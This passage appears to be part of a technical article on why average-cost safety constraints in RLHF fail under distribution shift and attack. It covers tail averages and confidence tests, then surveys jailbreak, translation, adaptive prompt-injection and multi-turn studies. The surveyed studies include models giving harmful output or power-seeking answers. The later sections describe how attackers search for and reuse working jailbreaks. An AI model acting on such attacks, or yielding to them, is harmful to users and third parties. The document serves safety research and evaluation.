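The minimisation formula comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose investment portfolios with a low risk of large losses. In his later tutorial, Rockafellar describes the more general result that any measure of risk satisfying a few basic axioms equals the worst expected loss over a set of alternative probabilities, which depends on the measure.

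Machine-learning researchers then interpreted the tail average as the average over the worst subpopulation of a given size. If no prompt's share grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, the new mixture is a subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the old one. In the example, a developer could build the deployment mixture from 200 of every 10,000 training prompts: 80 benign, 20 plainly harmful and all 100 disguised. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) uses the tail average to measure performance on the worst minority of a given size. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) covers the case that matters here, in which the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for each input does not. Both papers use the worst subpopulation to train models, whereas *Evaluating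 Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses it to evaluate a fixed model.

### How small a shift breaks the limit?

It may be hard to justify any particular value of $\alpha$. Li and colleagues suggest instead fixing the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. They call this size a certificate of robustness. A smaller value is better because it means that even small subpopulations are safe enough.

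For the example policy and a limit of 1 percent, the certificate is about 63 percent. Average harm could exceed the limit if some prompts became just 1.6 times more common, so the policy can fail even on a subpopulation that makes up most of the training mixture. Shifts other than the worst possible one can also push the average over the limit. If the disguised prompts grew from 1 to 1.9 percent of the mixture while the other two kinds kept the same ratio to each other, the average would be above 1 percent.

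The 0.67 percent average doesn't show any of this. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) argues that a fairness guarantee needs a bound on its robustness to shift, just as a published measurement needs an error bar. The same argument applies to harm rates, and the certificate would be one way to report such a bound.

### Averages over prompts or over responses

To compute a tail average, a developer must first decide whether to rank prompts or individual responses. The calculation above ranks prompts by their harm rates. Ranking responses gives a different answer. Harmful responses make up 0.67 percent of all responses in training, so they all fit inside the worst 2 percent, and the tail average is $0.67/2$, or 33.5 percent. Multiplying the training harm rate by the largest density ratio gives the same figure.

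The two agree because ranking responses allows for a shift that selects harmful responses as well as risky prompts. A change in what users send can't select among the possible responses to a prompt, since the policy still picks each response at random. Duchi and colleagues show that the worst case over inputs and outcomes together is always at least as high as the worst case over inputs alone, and they find that the joint worst case is often too pessimistic.

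The distinction also matters for measurement. With one response per prompt, each prompt's observed harm rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so the tail includes many prompts that happened to get a bad response. Duchi and colleagues note that repeated observations solve this problem but are impossible when each input is a unique person. But a developer can send a language model the same prompt a hundred times. When repeated sampling is impractical, a developer can follow Li and colleagues, who train a second model to predict expected loss from input features, then compute a tail average with a correction for that model's errors.

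The choice of features matters too. Li and colleagues study a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, whose errors vary considerably between groups defined by both age and race. Checking age and race separately is a poor way to find these differences. Broad categories of prompt can mislead in the same way. If half of the disguised prompts use a trick that never works and the other half use one that works 80 percent of the time, their average harm rate is 40 percent. If users then learn which trick works and drop the other, the deployment average rises from 20.2 to 40.2 percent, even though disguised prompts still make up half of the total. A developer who tracks only the three broad kinds would find a largest ratio of 50 and compute a worst case of 21 percent, but the true ratio for the working trick is 100.

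### A bound from the variance

The largest density ratio can be a crude summary of a shift, because a single rare prompt that becomes a thousand times more common makes $W$ at least 1,000 even if the rest of the mixture hardly changes. The chi-square divergence takes an average over all prompts instead:

$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\big[(w(x)-1)^2\big]=\sum_x\frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)}-1.$$

It is zero when the mixtures are identical. To connect it to harm, write $\bar c$ for the training average. Because $w-1$ averages to zero over the training mixture, subtracting $\bar c$ from the harm rates changes nothing:

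$$\mathbb{E}_q[c]-\bar c=\mathbb{E}_p\big[(w-1)(c-\bar c)\big]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)\;\mathrm{Var}_p(c)}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the variance measures how much harm rates differ across training prompts. Average harm can therefore rise a lot only if the mixture changes a lot and the harm rates differ a lot between prompts. If every prompt had the same harm rate, changing the mixture would not change the average harm.

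In the example, the divergence is about 24.3 and the standard deviation of the harm rates is 3.99 percentage points. The square root of 24.3 is about 4.93, so the increase is at most 19.7 points and the deployment average is at most 20.3 percent. The true value, 20.2 percent, is close to this bound because the disguised prompts have both the highest harm rate and by far the largest ratio. A mixture of about 27 percent benign, 24 percent plainly harmful and 50 percent disguised prompts has the same divergence and reaches the bound exactly.

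A developer who knows only the average has to assume the largest variance compatible with it. For harm rates between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.67 percent, the variance is largest when the policy always responds harmfully to 0.67 percent of prompts and never to the rest. The bound then rises to about 41 percent, worse than the 33.5 percent from the density ratio, so most of the improvement comes from measuring how harm varies between prompts.

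Duchi and colleagues give exact worst cases for a family of divergences, one of which is the logarithm of $1+\chi^2$. There is no agreed way to choose among these measures or to decide how large a divergence to allow. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives no precise recommendation and describes the exact link between a divergence limit and the size of a subpopulation as hard to establish. An advantage of the tail average is that a developer can explain its one parameter plainly, as the size of the smallest group of prompts worth protecting. *DORO* (2021) makes a similar point about unlabelled groups. If the developer knows only the size of the smallest group, the tail average over that share of prompts is an upper bound on every group's average loss, and so is a suitably chosen chi-square worst case.

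### Signed costs and unseen prompts

When scores can be negative, a limit on the average implies none of the bounds above. If the three kinds of prompt have mean cost scores of −6, −2 and +8, the training average is −5.5, which is below a limit of 0, but the deployment average is +1.4. Multiplying −5.5 by the largest density ratio gives −275, which is not a valid upper bound because the deployment average exceeds it.

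The derivations fail at their first step if scores can be negative. A single term in a sum can then be larger than the whole sum, so $c(x)\le\tau/p(x)$ no longer follows. If the disguised prompts scored +500, the training average would still be −0.58, and the deployment average would be about 247. With low enough scores on the benign prompts, a policy can pass in training and have any deployment average. A bound exists if the cost model's scores never fall below some floor $-B$, because adding $B$ to every score makes them all non-negative. But that bound is $W\tau+(W-1)B$, which is 490 for a floor of −10, a ratio of 50 and a limit of 0.

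Rockafellar objects to average constraints for this reason. He takes a requirement such as the safety of a building and asks, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" He calls the expectation a "feeble" measure of risk because constraining it only requires negative costs to balance positive ones in the long run.

The tail average and the chi-square bound remain valid when scores can be positive or negative, because they use the spread of the scores as well as their mean. However, they then limit only the mean score in deployment, not the share of harmful responses.

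Prompts that never appear in the training mixture are a problem even for harm rates. When $p(x)$ is zero for a deployment prompt, the density ratio and the chi-square divergence are infinite, and the training average is the same whether the policy handles that prompt perfectly or always fails. If 5 percent of deployment prompts are of an entirely new kind and the rest follow the training mixture, the average harm rate could be anything from 0.64 to 5.64 percent. *DORO* therefore considers only new distributions that put no probability on anything outside the training distribution.

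Taken literally, this excludes almost all real use, since most prompts users type do not appear word for word in any training set. A developer can still apply the bounds to kinds of prompt, but has to assume that the policy behaves the same way on new prompts of a kind as it did on the old ones. Whether it does depends on how well the network generalises, and the constraint provides no information about that.

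### Does statistical confidence help?

So far we have assumed that the harm rates are known exactly. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a finite number of prompts, and a policy may meet the limit on those prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF using the Seldonian framework. Learning algorithms designed in this framework violate a chosen constraint with at most a chosen probability $\delta$.

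HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate policy on the first. During training it replaces the expected-cost constraint with a more pessimistic one,

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c(x,y)]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c(x,y)]\le\tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores in a sample. The factor $K(\delta)$ grows when the developer asks for more confidence and shrinks when there are more samples. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately make it larger than the usual formula would, because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, and the version that looks safest may partly have been lucky.

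The candidate then takes a safety test on the second set of prompts, which played no part in training. The cost model scores its responses to these $m$ prompts, and Student's t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the true average,

$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. With 4,000 test prompts, a $\delta$ of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10, $U$ is about 0.2 points above the measured mean.

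By the main theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose true average cost is above the limit is at most $\delta$. HC-RLHF returns a policy only when $U$ is at or below the limit, so this error requires $U$ to be below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ under the t-test. The theorem requires the mean of the test scores to follow a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. For bounded costs, replacing the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality removes this requirement but widens the margin.

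The probability $\delta$ is taken over runs of the whole algorithm, including those that return no policy. If every candidate were slightly unsafe, HC-RLHF would reject most of them, but every policy it did return would be unsafe. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), conformal methods, which also give statistical guarantees, keep the expected loss below a chosen level, whereas a Seldonian method aims to satisfy its constraint with high probability.

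### What the experiments with HC-RLHF tested

Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on the Qwen2-1.5B model, with a limit of 0 and a $\delta$ of 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training prompts resampled from a larger set. They checked the resulting policies on a large held-out dataset and found no failures.

If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4 percent of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. However, every candidate passed its safety test because the pessimistic constraint had already produced policies within the limit. The experiment therefore did not show whether the test would catch an unsafe policy.

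A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues note that they ran each setting only once. The extra caution did not seem to make the answers less helpful. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT-4-class judge rated the HC-RLHF model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model in 55 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

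The constraint is still a limit on a signed average, so it allows safety compensation. A score of zero also means less in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings, without the safe/unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the boundary at zero.

### More certainty about the old average

Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same prompt distribution in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common in deployment, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. They describe safety under such shifts as important future work.

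In the three-kind example, suppose the developer tests the policy on 4,000 fresh prompts from the training mixture and measures a harm rate of 0.67 percent. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, the t-test gives an upper bound of about 0.84 percent, so the policy passes. With 400,000 prompts the bound falls to 0.69 percent. The harm rate in deployment is 20.2 percent in both cases, because the extra prompts only make the estimate for the training mixture more precise, and users now send a different mixture.

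A large test can still help if the developer combines it with an assumption about the shift. If the largest density ratio is 50, the upper bound of 0.84 percent becomes a bound of 42 percent on deployment harm. To lower that bound to 1 percent, the developer must show that average harm on the training distribution is below 0.02 percent. At 95 percent confidence, this takes about 15,000 prompts with no harmful responses, and a policy that fails on 40 percent of disguised prompts would produce a harmful response long before that.

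Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make the same assumption in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, which proves upper bounds on how often a language model is wrong when it judges whether another model's responses are safe. The bounds combine the judge's error on its training data with a penalty for the length of the shortest computer code they can find for the changes made by fine-tuning. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, they cut this code from 576 to 80 bits, which tightens the bound without setting aside test data. But the bound holds only while the prompt distribution, the monitored model's weights and its system prompt all stay fixed. If a change in deployment alters the distribution, the developer has to compute a new bound. The distribution may include adversarial prompts, provided that deployment has them in the same proportion.

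### Testing for a mixture that has not arrived yet

A developer who can predict the shift can account for it in the test. In *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), several of whom later worked on HC-RLHF, developed a method called Shifty that does this for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. They note that a high-confidence guarantee before a shift does not imply one after it. Shifty multiplies each test result by the density ratio of its group, then applies the t-test to the reweighted results. It requires the new proportions of the groups but no data from deployment.

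With the deployment mixture from the example and 4,000 test prompts from the training mixture, a reweighted test would give an estimate of about 20.2 percent and an upper bound of 26.6 percent. It would correctly reject the policy. The margin of error would be 6.4 percentage points instead of 0.17, because only about 40 of the 4,000 test prompts are disguised and each counts 50 times. Writing more disguised prompts for the test would reduce this error with far less effort than collecting more prompts of every kind.

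If the developer knows only a range for each group's share, Shifty uses the mixture within those ranges that gives the highest upper bound. For example, if plainly harmful prompts could reach 15 percent of the total and disguised ones 5 percent, the worst mixture would have an average harm rate of about 2.4 percent, so the policy would fail a 1 percent limit even with unlimited test data.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census records, using classifiers that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The proportion of men and women changed between training and deployment, and the classifiers had to remain fair with respect to race. After the change, models from earlier methods, including methods with high-confidence guarantees, sometimes violated their fairness constraints, but Shifty's models did not.

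They also note that their guarantee can fail if the ranges don't contain the true proportions, or if the cases within a group change and not just the group's size. Census records list sex, which has few categories, but prompts come with no such labels, so a developer has to decide in advance which kinds to distinguish. The example with two tricks shows what happens when users switch from one variety to another within the same kind.

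## Why do attackers find the prompts where the model is unsafe?

An attacker tries prompts and keeps the ones that get harmful responses, which shifts the mixture of prompts towards those with the highest harm rates. Ordinary users also change what they ask for, but their reasons usually have little to do with the model's weak points.

### From an average to a maximum

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of prompts an attacker is able to write. A constraint on the average harm rate limits the first of these quantities, while a persistent attacker can approach the second:

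$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[c(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,c(x), \qquad\qquad \max_{x\in\mathcal{A}}\,c(x).$$

The average weights each prompt $x$ by $p(x)$, its share of the training distribution. A rare prompt therefore adds little to the average, however harmful the responses to it are, but an attacker can send it as often as they like. Density-ratio bounds don't help here, because an attacker who sends only $x$ makes it $1/p(x)$ times as common as it was in training, and this factor is large when $x$ is rare.

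In the previous section's example, the average harm rate would be 0.67 percent even if half of the disguised prompts used a trick that works 80 percent of the time. An attacker who knows that trick has a 96 percent chance of succeeding within two attempts.

The attacker first has to find a trick that works. Suppose there are 100 equally common tricks and only one works, again 80 percent of the time. All the disguised prompts together now add 0.008 percentage points to the training average, so the developer would hardly notice them. But an attacker who tries every trick twice has a 96 percent chance of finding the one that works, in at most 200 attempts. The attacker may also need to search only once, since they can reuse the trick for other requests or publish it.

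Large numbers of users can also reach rare failures without looking for them. At an average harm rate of 0.67 percent, 1,000 random prompts from the training mixture lead to about seven harmful responses. Whether the average is the right thing to limit therefore depends on the type of harm. The total damage from mildly bad advice grows with the number of bad answers, so the average tracks it well. But a single response with instructions that could help someone make a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm, even if the average is low.

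### Why safety training is thin where attackers look

A high maximum requires some prompts on which the policy is much less safe than usual. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation for why such prompts exist. A language model gets its general abilities from pre-training, which uses far more text than safety training and covers a far wider variety. As a result, the model can follow requests in many forms that safety training never covered. It answers harmful requests in these forms because it has learned to refuse only forms closer to those in safety training. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

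They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models at the time. Attacks designed around their explanations succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful requests they evaluated, including all 32 taken or adapted from the two companies' own safety tests. The developers already knew about these 32 kinds of request and had trained against them. A training mixture can therefore include many prompts on a topic but none that ask about it in a particular way, and a developer who counts prompts by topic would miss this gap.

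An expected-cost constraint doesn't create such gaps, but it does little to close them, because failures on rare forms of request barely change the average cost.

Wei and colleagues' second explanation, competing objectives, applies even to familiar kinds of request. An attacker can look for prompts on which helpfulness and safety conflict most sharply. The formula for the best policy shows how this could work. In the earlier example with only harmful prompts, complying had a reward 2 points higher than refusing, the multiplier was 1, and the policy complied half the time. If the attacker finds a prompt on which complying has a reward 5 points higher, with the same costs, the odds of complying rise to $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1. The multiplier, which was right for the average prompt in the mixture, is too low for this one.

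Both explanations remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates mismatched generalization as overfitting, in which safety training on limited data ties the model's caution to the patterns in that data.

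The success rates from 2023 no longer describe the leading models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of three other models to judge the responses. Fixed disguises, which don't adapt to the model's answers, had almost stopped working. The strongest adaptive search still broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5 percent of the requests, or about 900 of them. This pattern fits the mismatched-generalization account, since developers can train on disguises they know about, but a search can look for others.

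### A Safe RLHF model on jailbreak prompts

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) gave 120 unseen jailbreak prompts to a Safe RLHF model, which was trained with an expected-cost constraint, and to a model trained with their own method, CS-RLHF. The Safe RLHF model gave 98 unsafe responses and the CS-RLHF model gave 14.

The scores come from CS-RLHF's own cost model, which was also used to train the CS-RLHF policy, so the comparison may favor that policy. Pandit and colleagues also had people label responses to jailbreak prompts, but it is unclear whether these were the same 120 prompts. Some of the prompts they present as jailbreaks are plain harmful requests, such as a direct question about how to launder money through a business, so the 98 failures may include responses to undisguised requests as well as to disguised ones.

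A second test used human evaluators, who are more independent judges. They read both models' responses to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of harm, and judged 86 (43 percent) of the Safe RLHF responses and 17 (8.5 percent) of the CS-RLHF responses unsafe. The gap is still large, but the Safe RLHF model did much better here than on the 120 prompts. On a broader set of 1,172 prompts, people found the CS-RLHF response less harmful in 677 comparisons and the Safe RLHF response in 455.

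In Peng and colleagues' tests, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B gave safe answers to between 81 and 91 percent of prompts from a familiar dataset. On JailbreakBench, the figure was 57 percent. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but the drop is what one would expect if the constraint works mainly on the kinds of prompt in the training mixture.

CS-RLHF made a policy much safer against jailbreak prompts without constraining the cost on every prompt. Its training objective penalises the policy only when the average cost is above the limit, and Pandit and colleagues write that it enforces safety in expectation rather than for each sample. They also tested the two parts of their method separately on JailbreakBench. Changing only the objective cut unsafe responses from 43 to 32.5 percent, and changing only the cost model, which they trained on labelled jailbreak examples, cut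 them to 29 percent. Changing both cut them to 8.5 percent.

### Estimating the worst query from a small test

Someone else wrote all of these test prompts in advance, and testing 200 of them reveals little about the best prompt an attacker could find among 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate how effective that prompt would be, using only a small test.

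A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's response to it shows a given behavior. If the behavior is harmful, this is the query's harm rate $c(x)$. Even failed attacks are useful evidence, because a developer can sample many responses, or calculate the probability of a particular response from the model's token probabilities, to tell a query that produces the behavior once in a thousand attempts from one that produces it once in a billion.

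Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a set of $n$ queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the set. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-c(x_i)\big).$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if every individual query almost always fails. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, at least one works about 63 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues argue that in practice much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to work, so they focus on forecasting the probabilities for those queries.

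Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. To estimate it for large $n$, they convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log c)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. At the score that one query in $n$ reaches, that share is $1/n$, so

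$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad -\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

with $k=-1/a$ and $C=e^{b/a}$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^-6), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10^-4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the best query in 10,000 will work about 0.2 percent of the time and the best in 100,000 about 1.7 percent of the time. A developer who had sampled one response to each of 1,000 test queries would probably have seen no failures.

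To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four Anthropic models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

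Across all these settings, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were that close when 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000. That is still a wide margin, because a forecast of 2 percent could mean anything from 0.2 to 20 percent. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

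Underestimates matter most for safety, and 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72 percent of the time. The difference between the methods was larger for the behavior frequency. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4. Most queries are harmless or nearly harmless, and fitting their scores well does not help much with the few queries that matter.

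In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response with a telling keyword as useful instructions. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. It also worked on queries that were not attacks: across 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, it predicted the highest probability of choosing a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

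Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They state both assumptions and leave distribution shifts for later work. They forecast the maximum of a large random sample, which is more informative about attackers than an average. But an attacker who learns from each response isn't sampling at random, so the fitted line may not describe the prompts that attacker finds.

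### What adaptation adds

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

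Against two of the defenses, fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The developers of another defense had tuned it on earlier attacks, and two new adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96 and 98 percent of the time. A low success rate on a fixed collection of attacks is also an average over a chosen mixture, so adding known attacks to a test doesn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and picked the attack most likely to beat each defense. Their figures show that a defense can fail, but not how much work a typical attacker would need.

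*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of the search by using different language models to attack the same set of models in 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted every attempt. Attackers had 150 attempts in the first three columns and up to 320 in the last.

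| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did not fail in any of the 100 scenarios against the weaker attackers. A developer who treated these scenarios as a random sample would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 3 percent. Against a stronger attacker with more attempts, the model failed in 34 percent of the same scenarios, and the increase came entirely from the better search.

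These rates don't measure real harm. Kurakin and colleagues studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, gave the attackers harmless goals, and switched off the defenses that Google runs outside the Gemini models. It may be easier to make a model take a harmless action than a dangerous one.

Some attacks that seem to succeed through adaptation may succeed through repetition alone. In early trials for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker that could see its earlier results did no better over ten turns than it would have by independently repeating its first attempt ten times. An attack with a 20 percent chance of success has an 89 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

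VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that show the limits of repeating an attack. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98 percent of the time. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeed quickly on some targets and hardly ever on others, the kind of concentration that Jones and colleagues describe. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed.

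A developer can therefore make progress by making unsafe prompts harder to find, even if the model is still very unsafe on some of them. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. A longer search deters attackers with little time or skill, although the protection lasts only until someone finds a working jailbreak and shares it.

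### How much traffic do attackers need?

Attackers can do all this while sending only a small share of a service's prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. At most 4.96 percent of users' messages contained insults, manipulation such as jailbreak attempts, or requests for harmful content, and correcting for false detections lowers the estimate to 0.90 percent. Jailbreak attempts tended to come in the first message, which suggests that people had planned them. The rate of hostile messages varied 13-fold between models, mostly because the models had different users.

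The mixture of prompts also depends on the platform. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, about 3 to 4 percent of conversations on Perplexity were toxic, compared with 11 to 13 percent on Grok. Toxic language is only a loose sign of misuse, but the difference shows that one training mixture is unlikely to match every platform.

These are shares of messages and conversations, so they don't show how few people are responsible. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki that summarises Anthropic's June 2026 system card, requests for help developing frontier language models, which Anthropic restricts, make up about 0.03 percent of traffic and are concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. These figures are second-hand, and such requests are not necessarily harmful. If those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, restricted requests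 would make up as much as 30 percent of what they sent, about 1,000 times the share in the service as a whole.

Harmful traffic could be just as concentrated while barely changing the average. Suppose one user in 1,000 sends only disguised prompts to the example policy, while everyone else follows the training mixture and all users send the same number of prompts. That user gets a harmful response 40 percent of the time, but the average rate of harmful responses across the service rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 percent, which is still within the 1 percent limit.

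## How does ordinary use drift from the training prompts, and can training keep up?

Even people who don't intend to misuse a language model send it prompts unlike those it was trained on. They may write in a language the developers rarely sampled, mention a problem in passing during a long conversation, or ask the model to carry out a task on a computer. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that such changes often make a model less safe, though by very different amounts. A developer can update the training mixture as use changes, but this works well only for harms small enough to correct after they happen.

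A prompt, in the sense used so far, is everything the model reads before it responds, including all earlier messages in the conversation and the descriptions of any tools it has. A familiar request therefore becomes a new prompt when it comes at the end of a long conversation. The earlier messages include the model's own replies, so the distribution of prompts in long conversations depends partly on the model's policy.

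### Less common languages

As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that translating harmful English requests into languages with little training text raised their success rate against one widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Those translations were deliberate attacks, but Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that even when users meant no harm, these languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as languages with ample training text.

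For the leading models, this gap has almost disappeared. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran Deng and colleagues' test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 responses in ten languages. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within about one percentage point of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. More multilingual training data may explain the improvement, but the rerun did not test this explanation.

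The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still concludes that models are significantly more vulnerable in under-represented languages, although some of its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models. Tests that use single translated requests can also miss problems that appear only in conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) simulated long mental-health conversations in English and Chinese. The models overstepped their role significantly more often in Chinese, even though it is one of the best-resourced languages.

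### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes for risks that emerge gradually in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

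*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, November 2026), an independent test, reported much lower figures. In its scripted conversation, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking with what is in the cupboard, and also gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user gives all five signs in a single message at turn 21, and in the other they come up one by one. Three mental health support workers decided what a good response would be in each of nine scenarios.

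When the signs came together, four of the six models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick) responded well enough in 26 to 59 percent of conversations. When the signs were spread out, they did so in only 3 to 6 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68 to 97 percent and 59 to 87 percent. Both versions of the conversation were equally long when measured, so the drop comes from spreading out the signs, not from length.

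The figures from OpenAI and from Peart and colleagues show how much a result can depend on whether the test prompts state a problem clearly. They do not show that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5, because the two evaluations used different scenarios and standards. This kind of failure is also hard for a cost model to detect. A cost model that scores only the last message and reply would rate a friendly pasta recipe as safe.

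In other conversations, the danger is clear from the start, but the model gives in only later. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested eight models on 500 medical scenarios. In each one, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for medication advice. The user then asks two follow-up questions with the same goal, such as what other people take. The questions were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker would adapt them to the model's answers.

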